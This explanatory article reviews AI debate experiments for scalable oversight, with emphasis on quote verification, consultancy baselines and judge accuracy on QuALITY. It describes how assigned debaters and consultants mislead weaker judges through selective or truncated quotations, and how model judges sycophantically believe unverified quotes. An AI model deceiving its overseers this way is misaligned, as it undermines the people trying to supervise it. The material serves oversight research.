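# Quote verification and code execution as evidence checks in AI debate experiments

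## What is a debate experiment, and what can its judge check?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two experts, usually language models but sometimes people, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge with less knowledge or ability picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train models. A debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, so if honest arguments tend to win, training should favour honesty. Most experiments since then have tested the more modest claim that judges who read a debate pick the correct answer more often than judges who get some other kind of help. Judge accuracy is the share of questions that judges answer correctly.

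In many of these experiments, the judge can rely on more than the debaters' arguments. A program may have confirmed that a quotation appears in the source text, or somebody may have run a piece of code and shown the output. An evidence check is a procedure of this kind that takes little effort, does not depend on the debaters' word, and confirms or refutes one specific piece of evidence. When a judge does well in a debate with checks, the reason may be the exchange of opposing arguments, the evidence itself, or the knowledge that the evidence is genuine, and a single accuracy figure does not separate these effects.

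### Why researchers weaken the judge

Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards a model for sounding truthful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) stress in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that raters also bring prior beliefs and biases, which a capable model may learn to exploit. Scalable oversight is the search for supervision that keeps working as models become more capable than their supervisors, and debate is one candidate method.

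Debate is hard to test directly because nobody can tell whether the judge's verdict is correct on a question that no human can answer. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers, put the judge at a disadvantage, and measure how much a protocol reduces that disadvantage.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a version of debate that others have since built on. Two debaters each defend one of two answers. In each of three rounds, they read the earlier rounds and then write their arguments at the same time. After the last round, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. Michael and colleagues, who used human debaters for their main results, let the judge comment between rounds and end the debate at any point, with a small score penalty for each extra round.

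Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and no opponent replies. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy a worst-case stand-in for RLHF and means that judges start with even odds, as they do in a debate. Khan and colleagues allowed the consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that judges read about as much under either protocol.

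Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because half the consultants are arguing for something false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who asks a chatbot a question and must decide whether to accept its answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But nobody has instructed the chatbot to be wrong half the time, so accuracy under consultancy is a poor guide to how often people are misled in practice. It is useful as a comparison with debate, which shows what the opponent adds.

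Two further judges provide lower and upper reference scores. A naive judge sees only the question and the possible answers. If it beats chance, either some questions are guessable or the judge is a model trained on the material. An expert judge also has the full source text. Khan and colleagues measure a protocol's success by the share of the gap between these two scores that it closes. In a hypothetical example where the naive judge scores 50% and the expert 90%, a protocol that brings a judge to 74% closes 24 of the 40 points, or 60% of the gap.

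### Hidden text or weaker reasoning

There are two main ways to put a judge at a disadvantage, and the choice between them decides what a check can do.

Under information asymmetry, the experimenter gives the debaters something the judge can't see, such as a story. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This setup is convenient because the experimenter can use the best available model as judge, and it will still have to rely on the debaters for the missing text. Under capability asymmetry, nothing is hidden, but the judge reasons less well than the debaters. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known science and technology before non-expert people and weaker models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether a critic helps a judge check answers to code tasks when the judge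 can see both the task and the candidate answer.

The second design, in which the judge sees all the material but is less capable than the debaters, is closer to the real concern about superhuman systems. Kenton and colleagues argue that such systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so hiding an article from the judge models only one narrow kind of gap. But a capability gap is harder to measure. Carro and colleagues rely on benchmark rankings and acknowledge the limits of doing so. A judge that has all the material can also ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge.

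When the judge cannot see the story, confirming that a sentence occurs in it gives the judge new information. A judge who can already see everything learns almost nothing from a confirmed quotation, so a useful check has to do work that the judge cannot do, such as executing a program on a given input.

### QuALITY, the dataset behind most quotation studies

Most experiments with quotations use reading-comprehension questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Its 22 hired writers read whole texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and wrote ten questions on each, with four answer options per question. For each question, five other workers had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer, while another three or five could read for as long as they liked. The HARD subset contains the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of the hurried readers got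 wrong but that had a clear answer for the unhurried ones. New readers with unlimited time, taking a majority vote of three, reached 89.1% on a sample of HARD questions, so the questions are difficult but fair.

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues narrowed this further. They used only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, because real-world knowledge is little help with invented events. They kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, and cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option readers had picked as most tempting. Kenton and colleagues instead chose the wrong option at random. Only the debaters get the story.

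The wrong answer is meant to be tempting because Khan and colleagues found that language models often concede when assigned a hopeless position. The judge's accuracy is then high, but the experiment is worthless. A long story usually contains passages that seem to support the wrong answer, so both sides have real passages to quote.

A single quotation usually doesn't settle the question either. Readers rated 81.3% of questions in the HARD subset as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that a sentence or two could answer, and they capped quotation so that the two debaters together could reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge therefore sees only short excerpts, which may be verified as genuine but are all chosen by debaters with a stake in the outcome.

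### Evidence that cannot be faked: the pixel game of 2018

The original debate proposal, by Irving and colleagues, already called for giving the judge a little evidence that the debaters cannot falsify. When a question is too large to show the judge in full, the judge sees only part of it, and they wrote that "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". Arguing over whether a coin landed heads, for example, is not useful if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

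In one thought experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge settles a claim too large to check directly by testing a single number. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, which is more than the judge can count. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. That test decides whether the judge accepts Alice's total, and the only other work the judge does is some addition and subtraction. Bob's role is to direct the test to Alice's error. Irving and colleagues offered such cases as analogies from complexity theory and did not promise that real models would behave this way.

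Their actual experiment was much simpler and used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six random bright pixels. Two players saw the whole image, but the judge saw none of it at first. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns uncovering one bright pixel each, up to four or six in total, and the judge decided from those pixels alone. Players could choose pixels to mislead the judge, but they could not alter them. Search algorithms with full access to the judge played both sides, to approximate nearly perfect debaters.

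| Pixels shown | Random pixels, judge picks among ten digits | Debate, judge picks among ten digits | Debate, judge picks between two digits claimed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually cite the jump from 59.4% to 88.9%, which overstates the benefit of debate because the judge chose among ten digits for the first figure and between two for the second. On the ten-way task, debate added 15.0 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Irving and colleagues attribute the better result in the last column to commitment, because a liar who has to name the false digit at the outset cannot switch to another as pixels are revealed. Commitment is surely part of the reason, but so is the judge having fewer options.

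The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because players could reveal only bright pixels. To prove that a digit is not an 8, the honest player would have to show that the image is dark where an 8 has a stroke, which the rules did not allow. The revealed pixels were all accurate, but the judge could not use them to check whether a stroke was missing.

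In a companion game, human players argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal only one pixel per debate. Irving and colleagues played it only informally, and found lying extremely difficult. If a player falsely claims that a certain spot is green, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who doesn't reveal it in effect concedes the point. The option to check a claim can therefore deter lying even when neither player uses it.

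The 2018 study had no consultancy condition. A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added one, with a judge who sees 4 cells of a 36-cell image. The consultant chose which answer to defend and picked all four cells. The cells shown were genuine in every condition. Against a judge trained only on random cells, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9% across six image sets when the players searched as hard as they could for favourable evidence. The experimenters then trained the judge on the kind of evidence each protocol produces, and debate's advantage disappeared. On MNIST, a judge who saw only the cells scored 95.8% under consultancy and at most 92.3% under debate. In this toy setting at least, a judge who had learned how interested parties select evidence did not need an opponent to correct for that selection.

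### Who holds the check

Unlike pixels, quotations and program outputs are not inherently guaranteed to be genuine, so they have to be checked. Experiments differ in who or what checks them.

In the most common arrangement, a program checks the debaters' quotations before the judge sees them. Khan and colleagues' instructions tell debaters that an external fact checker will compare each quotation with the story and label it as verified or not. Michael and colleagues highlighted verified quotations in yellow. The judge doesn't have to check the quotations, but does have to trust the labels. Debaters also see the labels, so they can point out when an opponent's quotation has failed. The weakness is that the program checks only the quotations a debater chooses to submit.

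Letting the judge run the check removes that restriction, but the judge must then work out what is worth checking. Kenton and colleagues gave both judges and debaters a tool that verifies whether a passage is in the article. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines a protocol in which a cross-examiner challenges a prover's claims about a long computation. The verifier then settles only the disputed claim, with help from an oracle, an outside source it can query. As in the primes example, the opponent must find the point where a check will matter.

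When only the debaters can use a check, it makes them better informed than the judge. Carro and colleagues list access to tools among the ways to create such a gap. If a debater reports that it ran the code and the code failed, the judge still has only the debater's word for it. The judge benefits directly if the output arrives by a route the debater can't tamper with, and perhaps indirectly if an opponent with the same tool can expose a false report.

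In some debate experiments, no participant has tools for checking claims. The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses mathematics problems, is told that no participant can execute code, search or use a calculator. A strict rule partly makes up for this: a solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it counts as incorrect, because the model might have invented the result.

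Debates on other subjects will need different checks. Michael and colleagues expect debates about programs to need code interpreters, and imagine that disputes over unsettled science might end with the judge running an experiment.

### Gain and dependence

Whether a check helps judges at all is a separate question from whether debate needs that check to beat consultancy.

The *gain* from a check answers the first. It is judge accuracy with the check minus judge accuracy without it, under one protocol:

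gain = accuracy with check − accuracy without check

The *dependence* of debate on the check answers the second. It is debate's lead over consultancy with the check, minus its lead without it:

dependence = (debate − consultancy, with check) − (debate − consultancy, without check)

Rearranging the terms shows that dependence is also the gain in debate minus the gain in consultancy. All the accuracies below are invented.

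| Invented case | Debate, with / without | Consultancy, with / without | Gain in debate | Gain in consultancy | Debate's lead, with / without | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% / 70% | 72% / 66% | 10 | 6 | 8 / 4 | 4 |
| B | 85% / 70% | 75% / 60% | 15 | 15 | 10 / 10 | 0 |
| C | 80% / 76% | 78% / 66% | 4 | 12 | 2 / 10 | −8 |

In case A, removing the check cuts debate's lead over consultancy from eight points to four. The check helps the debate judge most in case B, but it helps a judge facing a lone consultant just as much, so debate's lead doesn't depend on it. In case C, the check replaces part of what the opponent contributes, so debate adds more when the check is absent.

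In both definitions, "without" means that only the check is removed. For quotations, debaters still quote, but the judge no longer learns which quotations are genuine. An experiment that bans quotation removes both the evidence and its verification, so the resulting drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Measuring dependence also takes many judgments, because it is calculated from four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If judges are right about 75% of the time and each of the four conditions has 100 independent judgments, the standard error is about 4.3 points for each accuracy and about 8.7 points for the dependence. That is too large to reliably detect the four points of case A. Reducing the standard error of the dependence to two points would take nearly 1,900 judgments per condition.

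## How does quote verification work, and what does it prove?

A judge who can't see the story can't check quotations against it. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater with the wrong answer could then invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. Their safeguard is a short program that searches the story for each quotation. Because the program compares strings of characters and ignores meaning, it takes little compute and its results are hard to dispute, but it can establish only whether the quoted words appear in the story.

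### The matching procedure

Debaters put each quotation between a pair of tags, short markers that a program can find in the text. Once a debater has written an argument, the program takes each tagged quotation, converts it to lower case and strips out the punctuation. It does the same to the whole story and then searches the story for the quotation. If N(x) stands for a text x after those two changes, the rule for a quotation q and a source s is:

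q counts as verified if and only if N(q) occurs as one unbroken string in N(s)

The program replaces the debater's tags with new ones that mark the quote as verified if the search succeeds or unverified if it fails. It ignores text in ordinary quotation marks without tags.

Khan and colleagues explain both labels to the judge and tell the judge to trust only verified quotes and to treat words in plain quotation marks as unverified. A debater who copies a sentence perfectly but forgets the tags should therefore get no credit for it.

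Debaters see the labels only in the next round, so they can't fix a quotation that fails in the third and final round. The word limit can also cut quotations short. If a model doesn't produce enough arguments of 70 to 150 words, the program shortens one that is too long. When the cut falls inside a quotation, the program adds the missing closing tag and checks the remaining text, so a fragment can be labeled verified even though no debater chose where it ends.

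### Four quotations from one passage

Suppose that a story contains these invented lines:

> The captain had read the log twice. "I do not believe Orla opened the airlock," he said. "She was asleep when the alarm rang."

The question is whether the captain blames Orla, and the correct answer is that he doesn't. Without capitals and punctuation, the passage becomes "the captain had read the log twice i do not believe orla opened the airlock he said she was asleep when the alarm rang". Debaters submit four quotations, and all four are correctly tagged.

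| Tagged quotation | Relation to the passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was asleep when the alarm rang. | Exact copy | Verified |
| She was sleeping when the alarm rang. | One word changed | Unverified |
| The captain thinks Orla is innocent. | True paraphrase | Unverified |
| "Orla opened the airlock," he said. | Genuine words, cut so that the meaning reverses | Verified |

Both quotations that fail are accurate about the story. Changing "asleep" to "sleeping" is a harmless slip, but the label would have been the same if the debater had written "awake". The judge learns only that the words don't match, not whether the difference matters.

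The quotation about the airlock passes because its words occur in the story in that order, even though the debater has dropped "I do not believe". The program ignores punctuation, so it also accepts a new opening quotation mark that makes the rest look like a complete statement by the captain. Stricter handling of punctuation wouldn't solve the problem, since the words "Orla opened the airlock" would still match.

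An opponent can answer a partial quote by quoting the whole sentence, which also passes verification. The judge can then see what the shorter quote left out. A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no reason to supply the longer version.

### How other experiments changed the tool

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier version of quote verification that used a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which strings count as a match. Anthropic calls this check "somewhat strict" and notes that a harmless copying error received the same unverified label as an invented quotation. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's, so neither could point out the other's failed quotations or supply the words around a misleading one.

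Kenton and colleagues renamed the tag from "quote" to "passage". With the old name, models tended to look for things characters said, and they extracted nothing from articles without characters. Their judges nominally share the tool, but it works much as before. The program checks the passages debaters tag, and the judge sees the resulting labels.

The experiments also differ in how much debaters may quote, which matters when comparing debate with consultancy. Michael and colleagues allowed each human debater 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations, and doubled both limits for a consultant. The judge could therefore see the same amount of quoted text per round under either protocol. Kenton and colleagues gave consultants and debaters the same limit of 150 words per turn, with no separate cap on quotation. Two debaters together therefore had twice as much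 room for evidence as one consultant, which could explain some of debate's lead in that study.

Anthropic did not limit how much debaters could quote, so a debater could have copied out the entire passage and removed the information gap. Anthropic would have penalised long quotations if they had become common, but the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training.

Khan and colleagues' interface shows human judges verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow, whereas Michael and colleagues' interface uses yellow for genuine quotes. Michael and colleagues' interface also has a side panel that lists all the quotations so far in the order they occur in the story. This gives the judge a little of the context that isolated excerpts lack, such as which of two events came first, but it would not reveal the words missing from the airlock quotation.

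### What a match leaves to the judge

A match proves that the quoted words appear in the source in the same order, with none missing between them. The judge still has to work out who is speaking, when, and whether the story later contradicts the quote.

One of Khan and colleagues' debates was about a story in which Teena goes on a hike with her neighbour Eddie to look for uranium. The wrong answer was that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the way. The debater defending this answer quoted a passage in which Eddie does explain isotopes. The opponent replied that this conversation takes place over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for the explanation. The human judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence. A string search could not have found the problem, because the first debater's quote was accurate.

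The judge must also decide whether a quotation supports the debater's conclusion. Kenton and colleagues print part of a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debater arguing that they are the same quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. This statement supports the opposite answer, since a duct that joins another to form a third is not the same as the third. The program marked the passage as unverified, but only because the debater had used an ellipsis to join parts of two sentences. It would have verified an exact copy, even though the quotation would still not have supported the debater's answer.

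No quotation can prove that something is absent from a text. In a consultancy from Khan and colleagues, the question was how an organisation called the CPA prevents crime. The consultant argued, correctly, for a mixture of surveillance, public shaming and psychological treatment; the alternative was brain implants. The model questioning the consultant twice asked for text that would rule out implants, but the consultant could only reply that the story describes many methods and never mentions them. The players in the 2018 pixel game had the same trouble when they needed to show that a digit lacked a stroke. Searching the whole story for the word "implant" would have helped, but the program searches only for quotations that a debater submits.

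The source also has to be reliable. This isn't an issue with fiction, where the story determines what is true in it, but a verified quote from a mistaken news article proves only that the article contains the mistake. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that a quote-verification tool is realistic for scalable oversight by people.

In a debate, the opponent can point out misleading quotations that the program can't detect. Khan and colleagues tell debaters that they will earn credit for doing so. In a consultancy, the judge has to spot misleading quotations without having read the story, and selective quotation does mislead some judges.

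### Stronger debaters quote more accurately

Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters, made from several language models, by how often a judge picked their answers, then counted the quotes some of them used in debates against copies of themselves. The stronger versions of each model used more verified quotes. GPT-4-Turbo, the best debater overall, had a notably low proportion of unverified quotes. The Claude models quoted most often, but their quotes were shorter. The stronger debaters' verified quotes were also longer, which is informative because short strings are easier to match.

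An unverified quote may contain only a small error, so Khan and colleagues counted fake quotes separately. They called a quote fake if it had more than seven words and shared no short word sequences with the story. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer fakes than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and weaker debaters were more likely to repeat quotes.

Khan and colleagues think accurate quotation is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher. But part of the pattern comes from the methods they used to make debaters stronger. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several arguments and a second model, standing in for the judge, selects the most persuasive. The program labels the quotations before this selection, and the second model, like the judge, is told to distrust unverified quotes, so arguments with failed quotations tend to drop out. In another method, a critic model points out unverified quotes so that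 the debater can correct them. Neither method explains why GPT-4-Turbo quotes more accurately than other models that had the same help.

The check improves the evidence before the judge reads it, because the labels are used to select arguments. An experiment that hid the labels from the judge but kept this selection step would not measure this part of the benefit.

Michael and colleagues compared human experts with GPT-4. The table counts only newly quoted text, and the limit was 500 characters per round in all four conditions.

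| Condition | New quoted characters per round | Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 362 | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 402 | 2% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 35% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 26% |

Human debaters quoted nearly three times as much new text per round as GPT-4 debaters. GPT-4 stayed well below the limit, so the limit was not holding it back. Judges complained that it was hard to get new quotations from GPT-4.

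Human consultants quoted slightly more per round than two human debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to rely on evidence because their unsupported claims carry little weight, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility if the opponent fails to refute it. Consultancies also lasted longer, averaging 4.0 rounds to debate's 2.7. Over a whole session, judges saw 5.8% of the story in human consultancy and 3.5% in human debate, so any benefit of having a human opponent did not come from a larger quantity of quoted text.

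### Do judges act on the labels?

Labels are useless if the judge ignores them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to. They class this as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what one is told.

To test whether judges used the verification tags, the researchers took debates on 150 questions and changed the tags but not the quotes. In some versions they removed the tags, and in others they relabelled one debater's verified quotes as unverified. With the first judge prompts, accuracy stayed about the same in every version. Those judges read the quotes but ignored the tags, so an experiment using them would have measured almost no benefit from verification, even if the tags were perfectly accurate.

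Khan and colleagues then wrote a stricter prompt. It explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to reason, before giving a verdict, about whether the verified quotes gave grounds for trusting each debater. With this prompt, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotes were labeled unverified and low when the correct debater's were. The words were the same in both cases, so the labels must have caused the difference.

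The low score shows a drawback of trusting the labels, since a judge who does so will also mark down an honest debater for a harmless copying error. The test used deliberately false labels, so it shows that judges respond to labels but not how much accurate ones help.

Judges in other experiments may respond differently. Kenton and colleagues kept the explanation of the labels, but by default their judges had to answer immediately, without the reasoning step, so they may have paid less attention to verification.

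People seem to give quotes a lot of weight. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 of the 16 human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. The verification tool rarely hurt the honest side in the main human experiment, where judges gave 161 wrong verdicts. Unverified quotes from the honest expert contributed to 3% of the errors in consultancy and none in debate.

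## How accurate are judges who see verified quotes?

Judges who can't open the story but see verified quotes have picked the correct answer in 73% to 88% of debates, on questions where guessing would give 50%. How much of that accuracy is due to debate is less clear, because the experiments differ in who argues, who judges and what debate is compared with. Debate showed no benefit in the two earliest experiments, where judges could open the story.

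### Judges who could open the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets, short passages the writer highlighted in the story. Writers could not invent snippets, so the evidence needed no separate verification.

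The judges were 194 online workers. They had 90 seconds per question, with the whole story on screen, and could click on a snippet to go to the place where it occurred. This is a better check than a string search. In the earlier example, a judge who clicked on "Orla opened the airlock" would have seen "I do not believe" just before it.

Some workers saw only the story, some also saw both sides' snippets, and some saw the snippets and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report percentages for three groups of questions, which differ in how they chose the wrong answer.

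| Source of the wrong answer | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers called it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by about 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. The snippets repeated text already on the judge's screen, and their authenticity was never in doubt. They helped by showing hurried readers where to look, and the median time per question fell from 69 seconds to 54.

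The arguments may have been unhelpful because neither writer could answer the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by having ten writers add counter-arguments, with optional further snippets. The 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment. They all saw the story and the snippets, and the experiment compared judgments made with and without the arguments.

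Judges without arguments were correct 74.8% of the time, while those with arguments were correct 72.8% of the time after the first turn and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These figures count abstentions as incorrect. When judges did answer, they were correct about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, 82% to 83% of answers were correct with or without arguments. None of the differences was statistically significant. In a sample that the researchers rated by hand, 90% of counter-arguments for the correct answer and 85% of those for the wrong one clearly responded to the opposing argument.

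Neither experiment included consultancy, and neither provides much evidence about judges who depend on the debaters for the facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage, and suggests that part of the advantage comes from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge. If so, a judge who has the text and five minutes to search it needs debaters less.

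### Judges who could not

Michael and colleagues did not give judges access to the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people. People also judged 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4 argued.

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and its margin of error is about ten points, so the true difference could be close to zero or close to twenty points. The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because debates began in February 2023 but the researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the set of participants changed over those months.

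With GPT-4 arguing, judges scored 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 rarely misled judges as a consultant. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the correct one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. An opponent has little to expose when a consultant rarely misleads the judge, so the GPT-4 result is weak evidence against debate between more capable models. The margin of error is also about 12 points, enough to hide a lead for debate as large as the one in the human experiments.

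Khan and colleagues used a more persuasive debater, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts selected for each argument. In the main human experiment, 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Debate judges were more accurate both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions between rounds (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear.

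When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge as well, it scored 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy.

| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | −2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 22 |

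A judge's confidence is also useful if it tracks accuracy, because a supervisor can then set aside the doubtful cases. Khan and colleagues found that human judges of debates tended to be underconfident. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Pooling the verdicts of six judges, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy in debate as high as 98%. But in Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who said they were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

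### The quote check was on in both protocols

In every row of the table above, the judge saw verified quotes in both consultancy and debate. The last column therefore measures how much having an opponent helps a judge who can already tell genuine quotations from invented ones, not how much quote verification helps.

In the third row, debate led consultancy by ten points with the check. If the same judges would have scored 78% in debate and 68% in consultancy without any labels, then the check added ten points under either protocol, and debate's dependence on it was zero. If they would instead have scored 70% in debate and 68% in consultancy, debate's lead would have been only two points without the check, a dependence of eight points. The published accuracies are equally compatible with both cases. Khan and colleagues found in a separate test that model judges were less accurate when the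 experts argued without quotations, but that test removed the evidence along with the labels. They limit their conclusions to settings in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

Comparing judges who see a debate with naive judges doesn't isolate the effect of quote verification either, because a debate adds quotations, labels, arguments and an opponent all at once.

### The share of the gap that debate closes

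The naive judge is more useful for putting accuracies on a common scale, as the lower end of the gap that Khan and colleagues use to measure a protocol's success. As a formula:

share of gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

The result is negative if the protocol makes the judge worse.

The GPT-4-Turbo judge had a naive accuracy of 48% and an expert accuracy of 92.5%. With debate, its accuracy was 75.6%, which recovered 27.6 points of the 44.5-point gap, or 62%. Consultancy recovered about 6 points, or 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, the researchers report that debate recovered 60% of the gap.

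The human figures are much less certain, because the two reference scores come from elsewhere. The naive score of 60% is based on 24 other questions. For the expert score, the researchers cite the 89% that Pang and colleagues' readers achieved with unlimited time, rather than testing human experts themselves. That figure is probably too low here, since the experiment kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. The table shows how much the choice of reference score matters.

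| Assumed accuracy of human experts | Gap recovered by debate (88%) | Gap recovered by consultancy (78%) |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 97% | 62% |
| 100% | 70% | 45% |

So the 97% does not show that a debate is practically as good as reading the story. Michael and colleagues had no naive judges, so the same calculation for their study needs a different starting point. A starting point of 50% is reasonable, because their judges put the odds between 45% and 55% at the start of 91% of debates. The researchers estimate from the debaters' ratings of the questions that a perfect judge would have matched the official answer about 92.5% of the time. On those assumptions, human debate recovered 80% of the gap between 50% and 92.5%, and human consultancy recovered 56%.

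The naive score is also a check on whether the judge remembers the stories from training, which is likely to be a bigger problem now than it was then. Michael and colleagues think that GPT-4 probably saw the stories in training. GPT-4-Turbo's naive score of 48% suggests that it remembered nothing useful, but that model dates from 2023. Current models are far more capable, and anyone repeating the experiment with one of them as judge would have to measure its naive accuracy. The other percentages also come from old models, and there's no reason to expect a current debater or judge to reproduce them.

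### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

If debate is to work as a way of training models, judges should become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this without training anything. Their ranking of 20 debaters came from debates before a GPT-4-Turbo judge, whose verdicts they converted into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

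chance that the judge picks debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time. A debater wins whenever the judge picks its answer, so ratings can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct.

The researchers then brought in the correct answers and gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers, E_C, and another for defending incorrect ones, E_I. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so

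judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

Judge accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If a debater became 100 points more persuasive on both sides, accuracy would not change. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct side.

More persuasive debaters were better at defending both correct and incorrect answers, but they improved more on correct ones. When Khan and colleagues ran debates between copies of the same model on a separate set of questions, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' persuasiveness. The trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. In a smaller test with human judges, accuracy was lower in debates between less persuasive models than in debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

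On these questions, good arguments seem easier to find for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and a debater who lies faces an opponent who has the same text. The quote check may also help, because arguments with failed quotations tended to drop out during selection. The experiment doesn't show whether persuasion would still favour the truth if the judge couldn't see the labels.

In consultancy, the trend ran the other way. Debate is a contest that one side must lose, whereas a judge can believe every consultant who comes along. Let c be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes and i the share of incorrect ones. Half the consultants are correct, so

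judge accuracy = (c + 1 − i) / 2

agreement rate = (c + i) / 2

A more persuasive consultant tends to raise both c and i. Accuracy falls if i rises faster, as Khan and colleagues observed. They suspect that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so they had more room to improve at defending incorrect answers.

The two formulas also cap accuracy at 150% minus the agreement rate, because c can't exceed 100%. A judge who agrees with 90% of consultants can be right at most 60% of the time, and a judge who agrees with all of them is right exactly half the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. So the judge's 54% accuracy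 in consultancy, and much of debate's 22-point lead, probably reflect its tendency to agree with whichever consultant it hears. Human judges scored 78% with GPT-4-Turbo consultants, so debate's ten-point lead in the human experiment is more informative.

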